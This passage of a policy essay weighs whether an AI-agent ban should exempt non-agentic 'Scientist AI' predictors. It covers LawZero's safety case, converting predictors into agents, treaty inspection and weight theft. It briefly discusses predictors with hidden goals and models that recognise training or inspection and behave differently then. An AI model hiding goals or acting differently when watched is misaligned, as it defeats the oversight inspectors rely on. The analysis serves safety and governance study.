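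The essay's other reason is that agents learn better, because they can choose which data to collect, which tools to use and when to stop. For example, a clinical trial that adapts as results arrive can often finish with far fewer patients than a fixed trial. Scientist AI could get part of this benefit by proposing informative experiments for people to run. An agent that also managed its own searches and computing would probably keep some advantage, so the laboratory would be under pressure to add autonomy gradually, in steps that might each look too small to count as conversion.

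### LawZero's replies

LawZero's main reply is to separate predicting from acting. If a system has to act, ordinary software that people can audit would take the actions, and the predictor would screen each step. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agentic program that proposes installing a software patch. The predictor forecasts what the patch would do, as part of a wider system of independent checks that helps decide whether the installation goes ahead.

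Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such a combination may be an agent even though the predictor inside it is not. The combination's goals would at least be written in readable code instead of hidden in a neural network. That helps an owner who wants a safer agent, but it is less helpful to an inspector enforcing limits on agents, because the agreement restricts the combined system.

The safety case of July 2026 addresses a different worry, that training might produce a predictor with hidden goals. Its theorem is reassuring only if dangerous predictors are rare at every level of training error. To show why they might be rare, Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. To harm 100 users over 100 critical exchanges each, it would have to approve 10,000 harmful replies. If 1 per cent of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent,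 the share making all 10,000 would be $0.01^{10{,}000}$, or $10^{-20{,}000}$.

Real errors are rarely independent, and a single flaw could produce thousands of related ones. The theorem doesn't assume independence, so the example illustrates the idea without measuring the risk. The safety case does rest on several other assumptions:

- Training doesn't happen to favour dangerous predictors.
- Developers never reward or select a predictor for the real-world effects of its answers. Choosing between two saved versions by how well they had worked in use would break this rule.
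- Nobody has arranged the data or the starting assumptions to steer the system towards harm.
- The guardrail, which withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the estimated odds of a specified harm too much, also works over long series of answers. Many small risks can add up.

Inspectors could check some of this by reading the laboratory's training code to see whether it rewards outcomes. They could also confirm that training started from scratch, since the design rules out starting from an ordinary language model. But they would need access to the code and data, because the rule against rewarding outcomes is hard to verify from a system's answers alone. Testing can't prove that dangerous predictors are rare, though it can show that they are common.

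Tests on a finished system may also be less reliable than they look. LawZero describes experiments in which ordinary language models could often detect when researchers had disturbed their internal signals. The researchers discuss whether a model could use such traces to recognise that it is being trained. A system that could also recognise an inspection might behave differently during one.

Even if every assumption holds, the safety case covers only accidents. An owner or a thief could still deliberately convert the predictor into an agent. The guarantee also depends on the guardrail staying in place, and someone building a harmful agent would remove it. When LawZero released the paper, it said its researchers were already working on agentic systems built on top of the predictor. The guarantee does not cover those systems.

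### Conversion compared with breakout

Converting a predictor into an agent resembles the last stage of uranium enrichment, where a state that holds 60 per cent uranium has already done 98 per cent of the work. If converting the laboratory's predictor took 1 per cent as much training as the original run, the same 2,000 chips would finish in about 18 hours. Converting it with an outside program would need no further training.

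The 1 per cent is a guess, and the real figure could be much higher, since learning to act reliably over long tasks may take a lot of practice. With uranium, by contrast, physicists can calculate how much work remains at any level of enrichment, so the negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal could choose limits that kept breakout time at about a year. There is no similar formula for how much an extra day of training would add to an agent's abilities, so negotiators could not choose a safe level in the same way.

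Inspectors would be most effective before training and in controlling who holds the weights. One approach, modelled on the unused arrangement for peaceful nuclear explosions, would let other laboratories send questions to a predictor on monitored servers. A program using the predictor as an agent would have to send long chains of related questions, which the operator could limit or review. Planning a series of experiments would produce similar chains, so reviewers would have to judge what the questions were for.

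### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

The most important difference is that model weights can be copied. Stolen plutonium shows up as a shortfall in the accounts, but a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place. If the laboratory's model had 200 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, it would take up 400 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. Inspectors who counted the laboratory's chips every day could still miss the theft.

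AI chips are also general-purpose. A centrifuge plant only enriches uranium, but the laboratory's chips could train an agent as soon as they finished training the predictor, or run an agent built elsewhere. Inspectors would have to keep checking what the chips were doing, which would reveal much more about their owner than counting machines does.

A national laboratory is an easy case for inspection because the government controls it. But private firms lead AI development, and they would want to keep their methods secret from inspectors and competitors. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that governments can make companies accept inspection, but it mostly covers products whose makers don't depend on keeping every detail secret.

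Those firms' customers mostly want agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. Under the Montreal Protocol, substitutes gradually became good enough to replace the restricted chemicals, but a predictor is a poor substitute for an agent if the customer wants the work done rather than advice on how to do it. LawZero's plan to sell safety through guardrails for agents would also have a smaller market if the agreement worked, because there would be fewer agents.

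Finally, a predictor can do harm without being converted into an agent because, unlike reactor fuel, it can provide information that helps someone build a weapon. The laboratory wants to know which mutations would help a virus escape a vaccine, and a correct answer would be just as useful to someone planning an attack. Making the predictor honest would not prevent this misuse. The laboratory would need rules about who may ask which questions, whatever the agreement said about agents.

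### The case for and against an exemption

The best argument for an exemption is that governments are more likely to give up AI agents if they can still use other AI to develop vaccines and materials. Giving up agents means losing income and perhaps military advantage. LawZero expects its system to help with medicine, climate change and AI safety, and a government could show these benefits to its voters.

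One reply is that smaller scientific models would remain lawful without the exemption. In the example, the exemption reduces error by 15 per cent, and few governments would refuse to join for lack of that improvement. It also does little for the United States and China, whose companies would lose the most from limits on agents. The argument for an exemption would be much stronger if large predictors could make discoveries that small ones can't, but nobody can say how likely that is until somebody trains one.

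The best argument against an exemption is that it preserves the skills and hardware for what the agreement bans. An exempt laboratory would keep a large cluster running and a team practised in training big models, and a government that left the agreement could redirect both within days. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a related point when it calls language models used as tools "an accelerant for when agentic-AIs do arrive". The post suggests speeding up research on agents and slowing down work on planning tools, so that agents arrive while the tools available to them are still weak.

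That remedy assumes that people will build agents whatever governments do, but an agreement that inspectors could enforce would make that less likely. A ban without an exemption would also leave many of the same chips and engineers in place, because companies would keep running their existing models. Exempted laboratories would at least keep some of those engineers where inspectors could see their work.

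This reply is more convincing for the biology predictor than for a general Scientist AI. A team that spends years on protein data learns some things that would help it build an agent, but its model would contain little knowledge of computers, money or people. A general predictor would already contain most of the knowledge an agent needs, and the team that trained it could convert it into one.
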